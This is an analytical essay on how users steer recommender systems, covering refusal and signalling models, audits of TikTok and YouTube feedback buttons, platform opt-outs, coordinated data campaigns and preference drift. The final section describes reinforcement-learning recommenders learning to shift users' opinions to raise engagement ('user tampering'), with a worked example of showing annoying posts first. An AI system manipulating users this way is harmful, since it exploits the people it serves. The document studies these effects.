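The model gives System 2 full control over refusals, which is a strong assumption about someone whose other choices are impulsive. On a feed that starts each video automatically, she may be watching before she has decided anything. The model still works if she lapses occasionally. If she means to refuse $a$ every time but accepts it by mistake 40% of the time, she is under the limit of 50% that applies when $a$ lasts 10 minutes and $b$ lasts 5. Her first successful refusal still moves the recommender to $b$, and the critical horizon is unchanged. If she lapses 60% of the time, $a$ brings the recommender an average of 6 minutes per offer and $b$ brings 5, so it serves $a$ even when it has identified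 her type with certainty. Her refusals then leave her worse off without changing what it serves, however far ahead she looks.

The limit becomes stricter as $a$ becomes more engaging. If $a$ holds her for 50 minutes and $b$ for 5, she has to refuse $a$ more than 90% of the time. The length of engagement therefore determines how much self-control she needs, although it has no effect on how patient she must be once the steerable set is empty. For very tempting content, the self-control requirement may be more demanding than the patience requirement.

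## Signals of disinterest: why they help and whether platform controls work

A user who refuses a tempting item to change her feed gives up all the value she would have gotten from it. If she could tell the recommender directly that she wants something else, she might still get some of that value. Shirali adds this possibility to the two-item model as a costly signal, an observable action that brings the user no direct benefit but shows the recommender what she wants. An extra click on a small button is an example.

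### A button in the two-item model

As before, everyone stays longer with item $a$, type 1 users value item $b$ more, and the other users give the recommender enough reason to show $a$ first. When $a$ appears, a type 1 user can now press a button at a cost of $c$, whether or not she accepts the item. Type 2 users want $a$ and have no reason to press, so the recommender can infer from a single press that a user isn't type 2.

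She still can't accept $a$ every time, because even when her type is known, the recommender serves whichever item gets more engagement. For $b$ to get more, she has to accept $a$ with a probability below $q$, the length of her engagement with $b$ divided by the length with $a$.

If she is patient enough, her best plan is to press the button and accept $a$ with a probability just below $q$. The first step is then worth about $r(a)q - c$ to her, and she gets $b$ from the next step on. Accepting $a$ throughout is worth $r(a)/(1-\gamma)$, so signalling is better if

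$$r(a)q - c + \frac{\gamma\, r(b)}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r(a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Solving this for her effective horizon gives

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r(b) - \left(r(a)q - c\right)}{r(b)-r(a)}.$$

Without the button, the numerator was $r(b)$. With $r(b) = 10$, $r(a) = 9$, $q = 0.5$ and $c = 0.5$, the button shortens the critical horizon from 10 steps to 6. If she refuses outright, she loses 9 on the first step and makes up 1 with each later $b$, so she needs nine further steps to break even. If she signals, the first step is still worth $4.5 - 0.5 = 4$, so she loses 5 and needs five further steps.

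The cost of the signal reduces her payoff in that first step. In this example, each extra unit of cost lengthens the critical horizon by one step. At $c = 4.5$, the cost cancels everything she gets from $a$, so signalling is no better than refusing.

| Cost of the signal | Critical horizon if $a$ lasts twice as long as $b$ | Critical horizon if $a$ lasts ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 steps | 9.1 steps |
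| 0.5 | 6 steps | 9.6 steps |
| 2 | 7.5 steps | 10 steps (she does better to refuse) |
| 4.5 | 10 steps | 10 steps (she does better to refuse) |

The button therefore helps least with the most engrossing content. If $a$ lasts ten times as long as $b$, she has to turn it down more than nine times in ten even if she signals, so she gains little from the first step.

In many economic models, people believe a signal only if it takes money or effort to send, because otherwise others would fake it. Here, a type 2 user has no reason to fake the signal, because pressing the button would get her $b$, which she doesn't want. So within the model, a platform can't justify hiding the button in a menu as a way to prevent faking.

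The button doesn't help a type get $b$ from the first step, which still requires enough users who refuse $a$. Shirali writes that signalling can enlarge the steerable set when other users favour $a$, but the formula in the theorem implies the opposite. In the earlier example where type 1 users were 80% of the population, they could accept $a$ up to 29% of the time and still get $b$ first. If they all pressed the button whenever they saw $a$, the limit would drop to 25%, because the recommender loses less by trying $a$ when the button will identify them after one step. This doesn't harm them, since they already get $b$ without pressing the button.

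### What the recommender has to do with the signal

The result assumes that the recommender records the button press, infers the user's type from it, and changes the next item accordingly. The recommender changes the item only because doing so is profitable. Whenever a user's behaviour conflicts with the button press, the recommender in the model follows the behaviour. If a type 1 user pressed the button but still accepted $a$ every time, her choices would reveal her type and the recommender would keep serving $a$.

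In another respect, the model probably understates the value of a button. It assumes that one refusal is enough to identify the user, so the button saves her only the enjoyment she would have given up by refusing. Real recommenders may need many skips before they respond, because a skip is more ambiguous than a press on "not interested".

Suppose $r(a) = 6$, $r(b) = 10$, $q = 0.5$ and $c = 0.5$. If the recommender needs 20 refusals before it switches, the critical horizon is 40 steps. If it needs 20 button presses, and the user can partly enjoy $a$ in the meantime, the horizon is about 27 steps. If five presses are enough, it is about 7. Most of the benefit in this case comes from the recommender switching sooner, so it matters a great deal how platforms respond to button presses.

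### Skipping and "Not Interested" on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues tested this in TikTok's mobile app, which they ran on simulated Android phones. To copy an account's history, they recorded the viewing data the app sent to TikTok, then sent the same data from new accounts that had not watched anything. When they checked four of these clones, TikTok showed them about as many cooking videos as the original account.

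The 15 runs were split evenly between cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each run, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Between 38% and 44.5% of the 200 videos were on the topic. For accounts that skipped everything, the share was 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for the other two topics.

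The clones then rejected the topic for 200 videos. Some skipped every video, while others watched each video on the topic and then pressed "Not Interested". The second group's signals conflicted, because TikTok normally treats watching a video as a sign of interest.

In a preliminary test on cooking, with two accounts for each behaviour, the button had by far the larger effect.

| Behaviour over 200 videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
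|---|---|
| Keep watching cooking videos | 30.5% |
| Skip everything | 16% |
| Watch cooking videos, then press "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account that had never shown an interest in cooking. TikTok's recommender therefore does not behave like the one in Shirali's model, which would have kept serving cooking videos to accounts that watched them all. One possible reason is that people who press the button and see no change may leave the app, which the model does not allow.

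The test also gives a rough estimate of the effect of each press, about five fewer cooking videos. If the accounts pressed the button on every cooking video they saw, each pressed it about 10 times and saw about 51 fewer cooking videos than an account that kept watching. For a user who values a cooking video at 9 and the video that replaces it at 10, a press is worthwhile if the effort counts for less than about 5 on the same scale, even if she has to keep pressing indefinitely. Skipping at the rate measured in the same test would not have been worthwhile for her, however patient she was.

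The advantage was less consistent in the 15 main runs. The button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of them, and the other five showed no significant difference.

In the last phase, some accounts went back to watching the topic while their twins kept rejecting it. The table counts the runs in which this led to a relapse, meaning the account received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

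| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button's effect thus seems to last longer, but this may be partly because accounts that had used it saw few videos on the topic and so had fewer chances to show renewed interest. Relapse is measured against an account that was still rejecting the topic, so it doesn't mean that the feed returned to its original state.

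Unlike real people, the accounts also rejected only one topic and never stopped rejecting it. Many TikTok users believe that "Not Interested" does nothing. Kaplan and colleagues point out that these users may have good reason to be disappointed even if the button has a measurable effect. Someone who never wants to see another betting video won't be satisfied with seeing one in twenty.

### Two YouTube studies with opposite rankings

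Earlier studies of YouTube reached very different conclusions about a similar button. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) used recommendation data shared by 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every suggested video. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension activated one of YouTube's own controls in the background, chosen at random for each person. The researchers analysed more than 567 million recommendations, as Deccan Herald reported, to see how many unwanted ones each control prevented.

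*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) used simulated users instead. In August 2022, the study had 139 automated accounts each watch 40 videos on one of four topics (the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right). That topic then made up 20% to 37% of their homepage recommendations. Each account tried to get rid of it by repeating a single strategy 40 times.

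| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% on videos already watched, 30% on recommended ones |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" came last in one study and first in the other, probably in part because it was used more persistently in the second. Mozilla's volunteers rejected videos they disliked on any subject and otherwise used YouTube as usual. They may have watched videos similar to those they had rejected, or also pressed YouTube's own buttons. The automated accounts pressed the same button on the same topic up to 40 times in a row and watched nothing in between.

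The studies also measured different things. After the automated accounts used "Don't recommend channel", at most 2% of their recommendations came from the blocked channels, but 16% to 24% came from other channels on the same topic. The button blocks the chosen channel and does little else. Mozilla measured how closely later recommendations resembled the rejected video, which may make this button look more effective because the most similar videos often come from the same channel.

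The percentages for the automated accounts also come from small samples. Liu and colleagues ran five accounts for each combination of topic and strategy and recorded ten homepage recommendations from each. When "Not interested" cut alt-right content from 18% to zero, that was a drop from nine videos out of 50 to none. This is enough to show that the button can work well, but not that it works better than deleting videos from the watch history.

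The two studies are compatible if the controls work for people who use them repeatedly and consistently, which few people do. This seems to match users' experience. One of Mozilla's participants complained that "you routinely have to prune things away", and 39.3% of those surveyed felt that the controls had no effect on their recommendations, according to DataEthics. The volunteers are the better guide to what an ordinary user can expect, because they were real people with ordinary habits. The automated accounts show what a very determined user could achieve.

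None of the strategies significantly reduced the topic in the recommendations YouTube shows beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues always collected these recommendations while playing the same video on the unwanted topic, and they suggest that the playing video affects them more than anything the user did earlier. Someone who still watches an occasional video on a topic will therefore see more of it recommended beside that video, whatever buttons she has pressed.

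### Finding the button

People can't benefit from a button they don't know about. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, kept the 274 who passed attention checks, and weighted their answers to match the country's adult YouTube users.

| Button | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted recommendations | Rated effectiveness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
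| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The usage figures cover only people who knew about the button and had received unwanted recommendations, and the ratings cover only those who had also used the button to deal with them. Most people who knew about "Not interested" did use it, so the main obstacle was that 44% had never noticed it. Users considered "Dislike", the best-known button, the least effective.

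In Shirali's model, the platform can lower $c$ by making the button easier to reach. On TikTok, users had to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find "Not Interested", and on YouTube the button was in a drop-down menu. Liu and colleagues report that in Mozilla's experiment, people were more than twice as likely to reject a recommendation when the button was clearly visible on it.

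Even with a visible button, a user can reject an unwanted video only after receiving it. Pressing the button also doesn't show whether she objects to the subject, the creator or just that one video.

### Requests in plain language

In 2025 and 2026, platforms began to offer controls that let users say in advance what they want to see. Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", first for Reels, its short videos. The feature shows each user a list of the interests Instagram has recently inferred (9to5Mac, *Instagram now lets you take control of your feed (somewhat)*). In June 2026, Instagram extended these controls to its main feed, but users still could not ask for more posts from accounts they followed (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*).

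Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, describes several other controls:

- On Facebook, users can describe their interests and give feedback in their own words. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, announced this on 13 October 2026. A large language model interprets the request, and recommendations can change within the same session.
- On Threads, users can address the algorithm in a public post.
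- On TikTok, users can adjust how much they see of broad topics and filter out videos by keyword. TikTok states that its topic settings do not remove a subject entirely.

Users can express preferences in a sentence that they can't express with a click. Trattner's example is a reader who wants to keep her local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos. Shirali's listener could ask for calm music until she finishes work, which would tell the app her type for this session without affecting what it plays in the evening.

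But a request only helps if the recommender acts on it. Meta says Facebook combines users' instructions with its existing signals. So a request for fewer disaster videos is one signal among many, and the user's own viewing may contradict it.

### When a request conflicts with behaviour

Under Bayes' rule, a request can wear off if the recommender treats it as ordinary evidence. Suppose the recommender estimates a 90% chance that a user wants disaster videos, or odds of 9 to 1. She asks for fewer, and the recommender treats this as strong evidence and divides the odds by 100, which lowers its estimate to about 8%. It still shows her a disaster video now and then, and she finishes each one. If people who want such videos are twice as likely to finish them as people who don't, each finished video doubles the odds.

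| Disaster videos finished since the request | Estimated chance that she wants them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 7 | 92% |

After seven videos, the recommender's estimate of her interest in the topic is back to where it was before she asked not to see it. These numbers are invented, but any recommender that counts a request once and keeps counting views will eventually reach this point if the views all count in the topic's favour. The request loses its effect fastest for users with inconsistent preferences, who can't help watching what they have asked not to see and so need the control most.

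In the TikTok audit, pressing "Not Interested" outweighed watching the videos for as long as the accounts kept pressing it. Once they stopped pressing and only watched, the topic returned in five of the 15 runs. Recent signals seem to count for more than old ones, which would mean that a user has to keep repeating the signal. The audit didn't cover written requests, which a platform may treat differently.

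A recommender may be right to relearn an interest that a user once rejected. Someone who rejected cooking videos in spring and watches them eagerly in autumn may have changed her mind, or she may equally be giving in to the habit she was trying to break. The platform can't tell which from her viewing alone, but it could ask her how long she wants a rejection to last.

Trattner proposes that platforms make clear the scope and duration of each request, such as seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month or excluding it until further notice. Under this proposal, a preference to see less could still adapt to behaviour, but a pause would hold for the full month even if the user read a related article. A complete reset, which Instagram has offered since 2024, lacks this protection. Instagram begins to personalise recommendations again from whatever the user does next, so they could soon rebuild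 the interest they wanted to remove.

A binding pause would also replace the willpower that the theory requires of users. If a user can exclude tempting items in advance, her deliberate side decides once and her impulsive side can't reverse it. The threshold no longer matters much, because she doesn't have to go through a difficult period of refusing those items. A keyword filter comes close to this, though it can only catch videos that contain the word.

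A platform that maximises engagement has little incentive to offer such a control for its most engaging content. In the earlier game with tempting and valued videos, the platform earned 10 from a user who watched everything and 5 from one who had committed to refusing the tempting videos. Combining users' requests with their behaviour lets a platform respond to users while still making the final decision.

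Outsiders can check whether a control works as described by following accounts over time. Trattner suggests testing whether an excluded topic comes back early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Automated tools could make such tests cheaper. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that learns by trial and error which likes and skips steer TikTok towards a given kind of content. It got TikTok to serve twice as much negative mental-health content as in a control experiment. The researchers suggest that regulators could use it to test how easily users can avoid harmful content, for example whether skipping is enough.

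### Opting out of personalisation

A user can avoid the problem of steering with a feed that doesn't learn from her engagement. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives her a right to one on the largest platforms. Trattner explains that Article 38 requires these platforms, and the largest search engines, to offer a version of each of their recommenders that works without profiling. Article 27 requires platforms that offer several ways of ordering content to let users choose between them and change their choice directly.

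The law does not generally require platforms to let users reset a personalised feed, nor does it guarantee that a correction lasts. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback tools with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission takes them into account when it assesses whether platforms meet their duties to protect minors.

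Teenagers in the United States gained an opt-out from personalised recommendations on Instagram through a lawsuit. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle the case, which 29 attorneys general had brought over harms to young people. Under the settlement, teenagers can make a feed without these recommendations their default. According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), the company will also remind them of this option periodically, and parents can require the setting. Most terms apply for ten years.

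*Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a new feed that shows only posts from accounts the user follows, in chronological order. Teens can apply it to the home feed, Reels or both. It became available in early December, but *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026) reported that adults did not get it.

In such a feed, a teenager who can't resist a video loses only the time she spends on it, because watching it doesn't bring her more of the same. She can also change the feed predictably by following or unfollowing accounts. In terms of Shirali's model, the opt-out gives her a fixed alternative with no initial sacrifice. Suppose tempting posts are worth 6 to her, the posts she values most 10, and the chronological feed 8 per step. If she is too short-sighted to steer, she now gets 8 instead of 6. Steering would still bring her 10 in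 the end, but because the alternative is better, steering is now worthwhile only if her horizon is longer than 5 steps, compared with 2.5 before.

If the chronological feed were worth only 5 to her, she would gain nothing from the option. Many people may be in her position, since the Twitter users surveyed by Milli and colleagues liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than a chronological one. Opting out also removes helpful recommendations along with harmful ones, so someone who wants to discover new music but avoid one distracting singer needs a more precise control.

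The Instagram setting is also easier to reverse than a binding pause. According to Hutchinson, users who have made the chronological feed their default can still open the algorithmic one. A teenager may choose the chronological default after some thought, then open the algorithmic feed on impulse when she is bored.

The settlement also addresses impulsive viewing more directly, by letting teenagers turn off autoplay and letting parents require that it be off. The next video will then start only after a tap or swipe, which gives the user a moment to decide whether she wants it. Shirali's model assumes that users always have a moment to make this decision.

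Both settings depend on someone choosing them, and a user who never changes the default will keep getting the personalised feed. Almost half of YouTube's adult users in the United States did not know about a button that was in the menu beside every recommendation, and an opt-out in the settings may be just as easy to miss. Meta's reminders and parental controls could reduce this problem for teenagers.

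## Steering by groups of users

A single user can change what a recommender infers about her, but she has almost no effect on what it shows to other people. A group can change what other people see because recommenders pool data across users. Many use collaborative filtering, which predicts how someone will react to an item from the reactions of people with similar histories. If thousands of readers start engaging with a little-known author's books, the recommender may suggest them to people outside the group.

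*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups that coordinate changes to their own data to change what an algorithm learns. TikTok users have organised such campaigns, for example to promote books by marginalised authors that they believed the algorithm was suppressing.

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 American adults for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* in May 2025. Twenty had engaged with content to make it appear in other people's feeds, 20 had avoided engaging with content to keep it out of them, and 32 had done at least one of these. Most of those who had engaged wanted to promote creators or causes they supported. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a TikTok video by a woman who was raising money. Eight of the 20 who had avoided engaging wanted to stop harmful content from spreading. The researchers did not ask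 whether people coordinated with others, so many may have acted alone.

### How a group can rescue a neglected item

In the model of Fedorova and colleagues, the recommender works from a table of how much each user engages with each item. It cannot learn every entry, so it keeps only the patterns whose strength, measured by their singular value, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A pattern's singular value grows with the number of users who share it. The recommender then shows each user the item it estimates she will engage with most. If it has learned nothing about her tastes, it shows her the most popular item.

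Suppose romance, fantasy, crime and horror each have 100 fans, and poetry has 16. Each fan engages with their favourite genre at level 1 and with nothing else. A pattern shared by $n$ fans has a singular value of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 for each popular genre and 4 for poetry. If the threshold $\tau$ is 5, the recommender drops poetry and shows the poetry fans a popular genre they don't like.

Now suppose that some fans of the popular genres also engage with poetry, at level 0.9.

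| Who joins | Singular value of the weakest pattern | What poetry fans get |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.0 | a popular genre |
| 3 fans of each popular genre | 5.03 | poetry |
| 20 romance fans | 5.26 | poetry |
| All 100 romance fans | 2.9 | romance |

Twelve users can steer the recommender if they include fans of all four genres, but 100 romance fans cannot. When every romance fan also engages with poetry, the two genres look like a single taste, and the recommender drops the pattern that would have distinguished them.

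Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign of $m$ members succeeds if they engage with the item less than any majority user engages with her favourite, and if

$$\tau^2 < \min\{\sigma^2,\; \eta^2 m + s\} - \eta\sqrt{n}\,A.$$

Here $\eta$ is how much each member engages with the neglected item, $s$ is the sum of that item's own fans' squared engagement, $\sigma$ is the singular value of the weakest majority pattern and $n$ is the number of popular items. $A$ is the members' highest total engagement with any one popular item, so it is smaller when their tastes are more varied. The condition is stricter than necessary. In the example, it guarantees success only with 28 members spread evenly across the genres, although 12 are enough.

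When the condition holds, the item's fans get what they want, majority users keep their favourites, and other minority users still get something they don't value, so nobody's recommendations get worse. But this measure of welfare leaves out the time that members spend on poetry they don't enjoy. In the model of Haupt and colleagues, minority users made a similar sacrifice to get recognised, whereas here members of the majority make it for them.

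The members also have to choose $\eta$ without access to the recommender's internals. Fedorova and colleagues give a simple procedure for calculating $\eta$ that tolerates small errors, but the procedure still requires estimates of hidden quantities such as $\tau$.

### Why a protest can help the platform

A platform that wants accurate recommendations gains from a successful campaign, because 16 more people get what they like. Fedorova and colleagues show that an engagement-maximising platform also gains. Its payoff in their model is the sum of all engagement, which rises by $\eta m$, or 10.8 with the 12 members above. People who mean to protest against the algorithm may therefore increase the platform's revenue.

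The result for engagement follows almost directly from how the model defines the payoff. The platform would gain just as much from a campaign that failed. The model also assumes that members engage with poetry on top of their usual reading. If they have only an hour to read, they may engage less with romance, leaving the total unchanged.

Data Skeptic's *Collective Altruism in Recommender Systems*, a podcast interview with Fedorova, suggests that protests can also help by giving platforms clearer signals about what users prefer. In the example, the platform gets clearer signals about the poetry fans, but its data about the 12 members become less accurate.

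### A simulated campaign on Goodreads

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a website where readers list and rate books. They trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 readers of young-adult fiction. For each reader, the model received her earlier activity and four books from 2015, and had to pick the two she had added to her shelf.

The model got at least one book right for 98.8% of 21,310 test users and both right for 66.9%, but it performed badly for readers of little-known authors. The researchers tested it on readers who had shelved books by at least one of ten such authors, using books by popular authors as the wrong answers. The model picked the little-known book in 47 of 149 cases, fewer than it would have by guessing.

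The researchers simulated a campaign by changing the records of 80% of the eligible readers who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books. They replaced each reader's less popular 2015 book with one of the ten target books and added earlier books by one, three or seven of the target authors. With one added book, the retrained model picked the target book in 145 of the 149 cases.

The campaign made recommendations slightly worse overall. The share of test users for whom the model got both books right fell from 66.9% to between 64.0% and 65.1%. The share for whom it got at least one right fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points, so Fedorova and colleagues call the loss minimal. But this measure is undemanding, because guessing would get at least one book right 83% of the time.

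The 149 cases also include only readers who wanted the target books, so a model that had learned to recommend these books to everyone would do just as well on them. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers. The researchers expect smaller groups to succeed too, but did not test this.

### Promoting a song through playlists

Much smaller groups can succeed if they choose carefully where to act. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans trying to promote a new song. For the simulation, they took a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to continue people's playlists and trained it on playlists from Spotify users. Each fan added the song to one playlist and changed nothing else.

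The recommender learns which songs tend to follow which, so the song's position in a playlist matters. One strategy is to put it directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Nearly half of the songs in the data appear only once, so a single fan can supply most of the data on what follows such a song. Another strategy is to put it directly before a song that is common in the group's playlists, so many fans reinforce the same association. This works better for larger groups.

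Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measure success by amplification, which is the share of other playlists for which the recommender suggests the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the fans changed.

| Playlists changed | Amplification, song placed after the rarest song | Amplification, song placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 22.8 | 0 |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 16.4 | 3.4 |
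| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 10.7 | 4.3 |

With 200 playlists, the fans got the song recommended for about 0.46% of other playlists. At best, a song received 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. Always putting the song in the same position, such as first, had almost no effect.

Fans need to know which songs are rare, but they can estimate this from public data. A group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the possible amplification by using Spotify's visible stream counts.

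Each new recommendation of the song displaces another song. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, though, fewer than 15% of these recommendations displaced a song that suited the playlist. The losses were spread across songs of all popularity levels, and the recommendations fans received remained as relevant as before. But the simulated fans were a random sample of all users. Real fans of an artist probably have similar playlists, which could concentrate both the gains and the losses.

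### How large a group has to be

Hardt and colleagues provide a general framework for such campaigns. A group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the people whose data a firm uses to train a classifier, an algorithm that assigns labels. Its members add a signal to their data, such as an unusual character in a CV, and pair it with a label they want, such as "software developer". They succeed if the classifier later gives that label to CVs with the signal. For a perfectly trained classifier, the success rate $S$ satisfies

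$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi\,\Delta.$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, and $\Delta$, which is at most 1, measures how strongly those data favour another label. The group competes only with people who already use the signal, so a small group can succeed if the signal is rare. The table below assumes the worst case, $\Delta = 1$.

| Ordinary data that contain the signal | Group size that guarantees 90% success |
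|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |

Hardt and colleagues tested this on CVs from a freelancing platform, using 25,000 for training. When group members inserted a rare dash every 20 words and changed the label, the strategy worked consistently with fewer than 125 altered CVs. When they could change only the text, they had to alter 1% to 5% of the dataset to get the label included among the predicted skills, and they could not reliably make it the top prediction.

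The bound applies to classifiers, so it does not directly cover recommenders, which have only a few slots to fill. But the playlist strategy uses the same principle, since fans pair their song with rare songs, where it has little competition. In the model of Fedorova and colleagues, a small group matters instead because it lifts a pattern already close to the threshold.

Members also have to follow instructions. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the CV experiment with some members using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong place. In some conditions, a group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one twice as large with a 40% error rate.

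### Free riding

People may prefer to let others do the work. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs $c$ and that outsiders get a fraction $\gamma$ of the benefit $S(\alpha)$. A self-interested person joins only if

$$S(\alpha) - c > \gamma S(\alpha), \qquad \text{or} \qquad S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

If joining costs 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once the success rate is above 0.4. An organiser could pay early members until the group reaches that point, after which it would sustain itself. But if outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the success rate would have to exceed 2, which is impossible.

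The romance fans who promote poetry gain nothing from it, so they need another motive. Fedorova and colleagues reply that members need to care only slightly about minority users, and their survey suggests that some people do make such efforts. Even so, if 12 members are enough and 30 have joined, any one altruist can leave without changing the result. Campaigns are therefore more likely to last if taking part is as easy as adding one song to a playlist.

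### Rival groups

Karan and colleagues extend the bound to two groups. If the second group's size is $\alpha_2$ and the first group's is $\alpha_1$, the first group's guaranteed success falls by a further

$$\frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_1}\,\xi_2\,\Delta_2,$$

where $\xi_2$ is the share of the second group's data that contains the first group's signal, and $\Delta_2$ measures how strongly those data favour another label. If the second group is twice as large and 10% of its data pair the signal with a conflicting label, the guarantee can fall by 0.2. If it uses a completely different signal, this term is zero.

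*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds that each of several groups can calculate for itself with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies. This is useful because rivals are unlikely to share their plans.

In a recommender, two artists' fans compete for a limited number of recommendations, so using a different signal does not remove the conflict. A campaign can also hurt people with a similar grievance. In the Goodreads simulation, the target books replaced the less popular book on each participating reader's shelf, so other little-known authors may have lost support.

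### Protest or manipulation

Sellers and political campaigns can use the same methods. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies technically resemble data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt an algorithm's training data, but argue that members of a collective are legitimately pursuing their own interests with their own data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner add that the fans in their study are real users who each make one small change and do little harm to other people's recommendations. Attackers typically create fake profiles and can degrade the service considerably.

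These criteria rule out a seller with hundreds of fake accounts, but not a political party with thousands of volunteers. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists could use the strategies in their paper to widen their lead, and that individuals who control many playlists could do the same. They leave open how to discourage this. Platforms also have trouble telling coordinated people from bots, according to Data Skeptic.

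A variant of the poetry example shows who might be harmed. Suppose 28 fans of each popular genre engage at level 0.9 with a propaganda book that nobody likes. The book's total engagement is 100.8, just above the 100 for each genre, so it becomes the most popular item. Fans of the popular genres still get their favourites and may notice nothing, but the recommender now shows the book to the poetry fans, whose tastes it has not learned.

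## When recommendations change what users want

In the models so far, a recommender can change what a user does but not what she likes. But real users pick up tastes and opinions from what they watch and read. A recommender that shifts these can get a user to serve its objective without resistance, because she comes to want what it shows her.

### A model of drifting tastes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's tastes and each item as vectors of length 1. Her affinity for an item is the inner product of the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If $p_t$ is her taste at step $t$ and $q$ is the item she sees, her taste changes to

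$$p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde p_{t+1} \rVert}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q)\,q.$$

The update moves her taste towards an item she likes and away from one she dislikes, then rescales it to length 1. The number $\eta$ measures how impressionable she is.

Suppose a user has an affinity of 0.8 for documentaries and 0.6 for crime dramas, the two genres are at right angles, and $\eta = 0.5$. If she watches a crime drama, the update adds $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ to her affinity for crime dramas, raising it to 0.9, and leaves documentaries at 0.8. Rescaling divides both by about 1.2, which keeps crime dramas ahead as her new favourite genre after a single viewing.

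| Crime dramas watched | Affinity for crime dramas | Affinity for documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

If the recommender's score is the sum of her affinities for the items it shows, 1,000 crime dramas score about 999.1 and 1,000 documentaries about 999.6. A platform that looked only at this score would hardly notice that it had started with the wrong genre. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if a recommender keeps repeating any item the user likes even slightly, its score falls only a fixed amount short of perfect.

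One result is "mode collapse", in which people start with different mixtures of tastes, but their tastes all narrow to whichever item the recommender keeps showing them.

Dean and Morgenstern propose that recommenders instead aim to keep users' tastes close to where they started. Always showing the item nearest to a user's taste doesn't achieve this, because her taste drifts toward that item. A random mix of items can hold her taste roughly in place, but only if the catalogue has suitable items around it and she becomes less impressionable over time. The recommender also has to infer her original taste from her reactions to items that are changing her taste.

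The update rule is an assumption about how people's tastes change, and it leaves out boredom. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users tire quickly of very similar content, which would push tastes in the opposite direction.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

A recommender that picks each item for its immediate appeal may change users' tastes by accident, but one that plans over a long session can get more engagement by changing them. Some platforms use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to maximise total reward over a sequence of actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, warn that such a recommender may learn to manipulate users' opinions because this increases later engagement. They call this "user tampering".

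Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Right-wing posts annoy her, and each one she sees raises her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a twentieth. The table gives her expected clicks if the recommender shows her only left-wing posts and if it shows her eight right-wing posts first.

| Posts in the session | Left-wing posts only | Eight right-wing posts, then left-wing |
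|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 55.2 |

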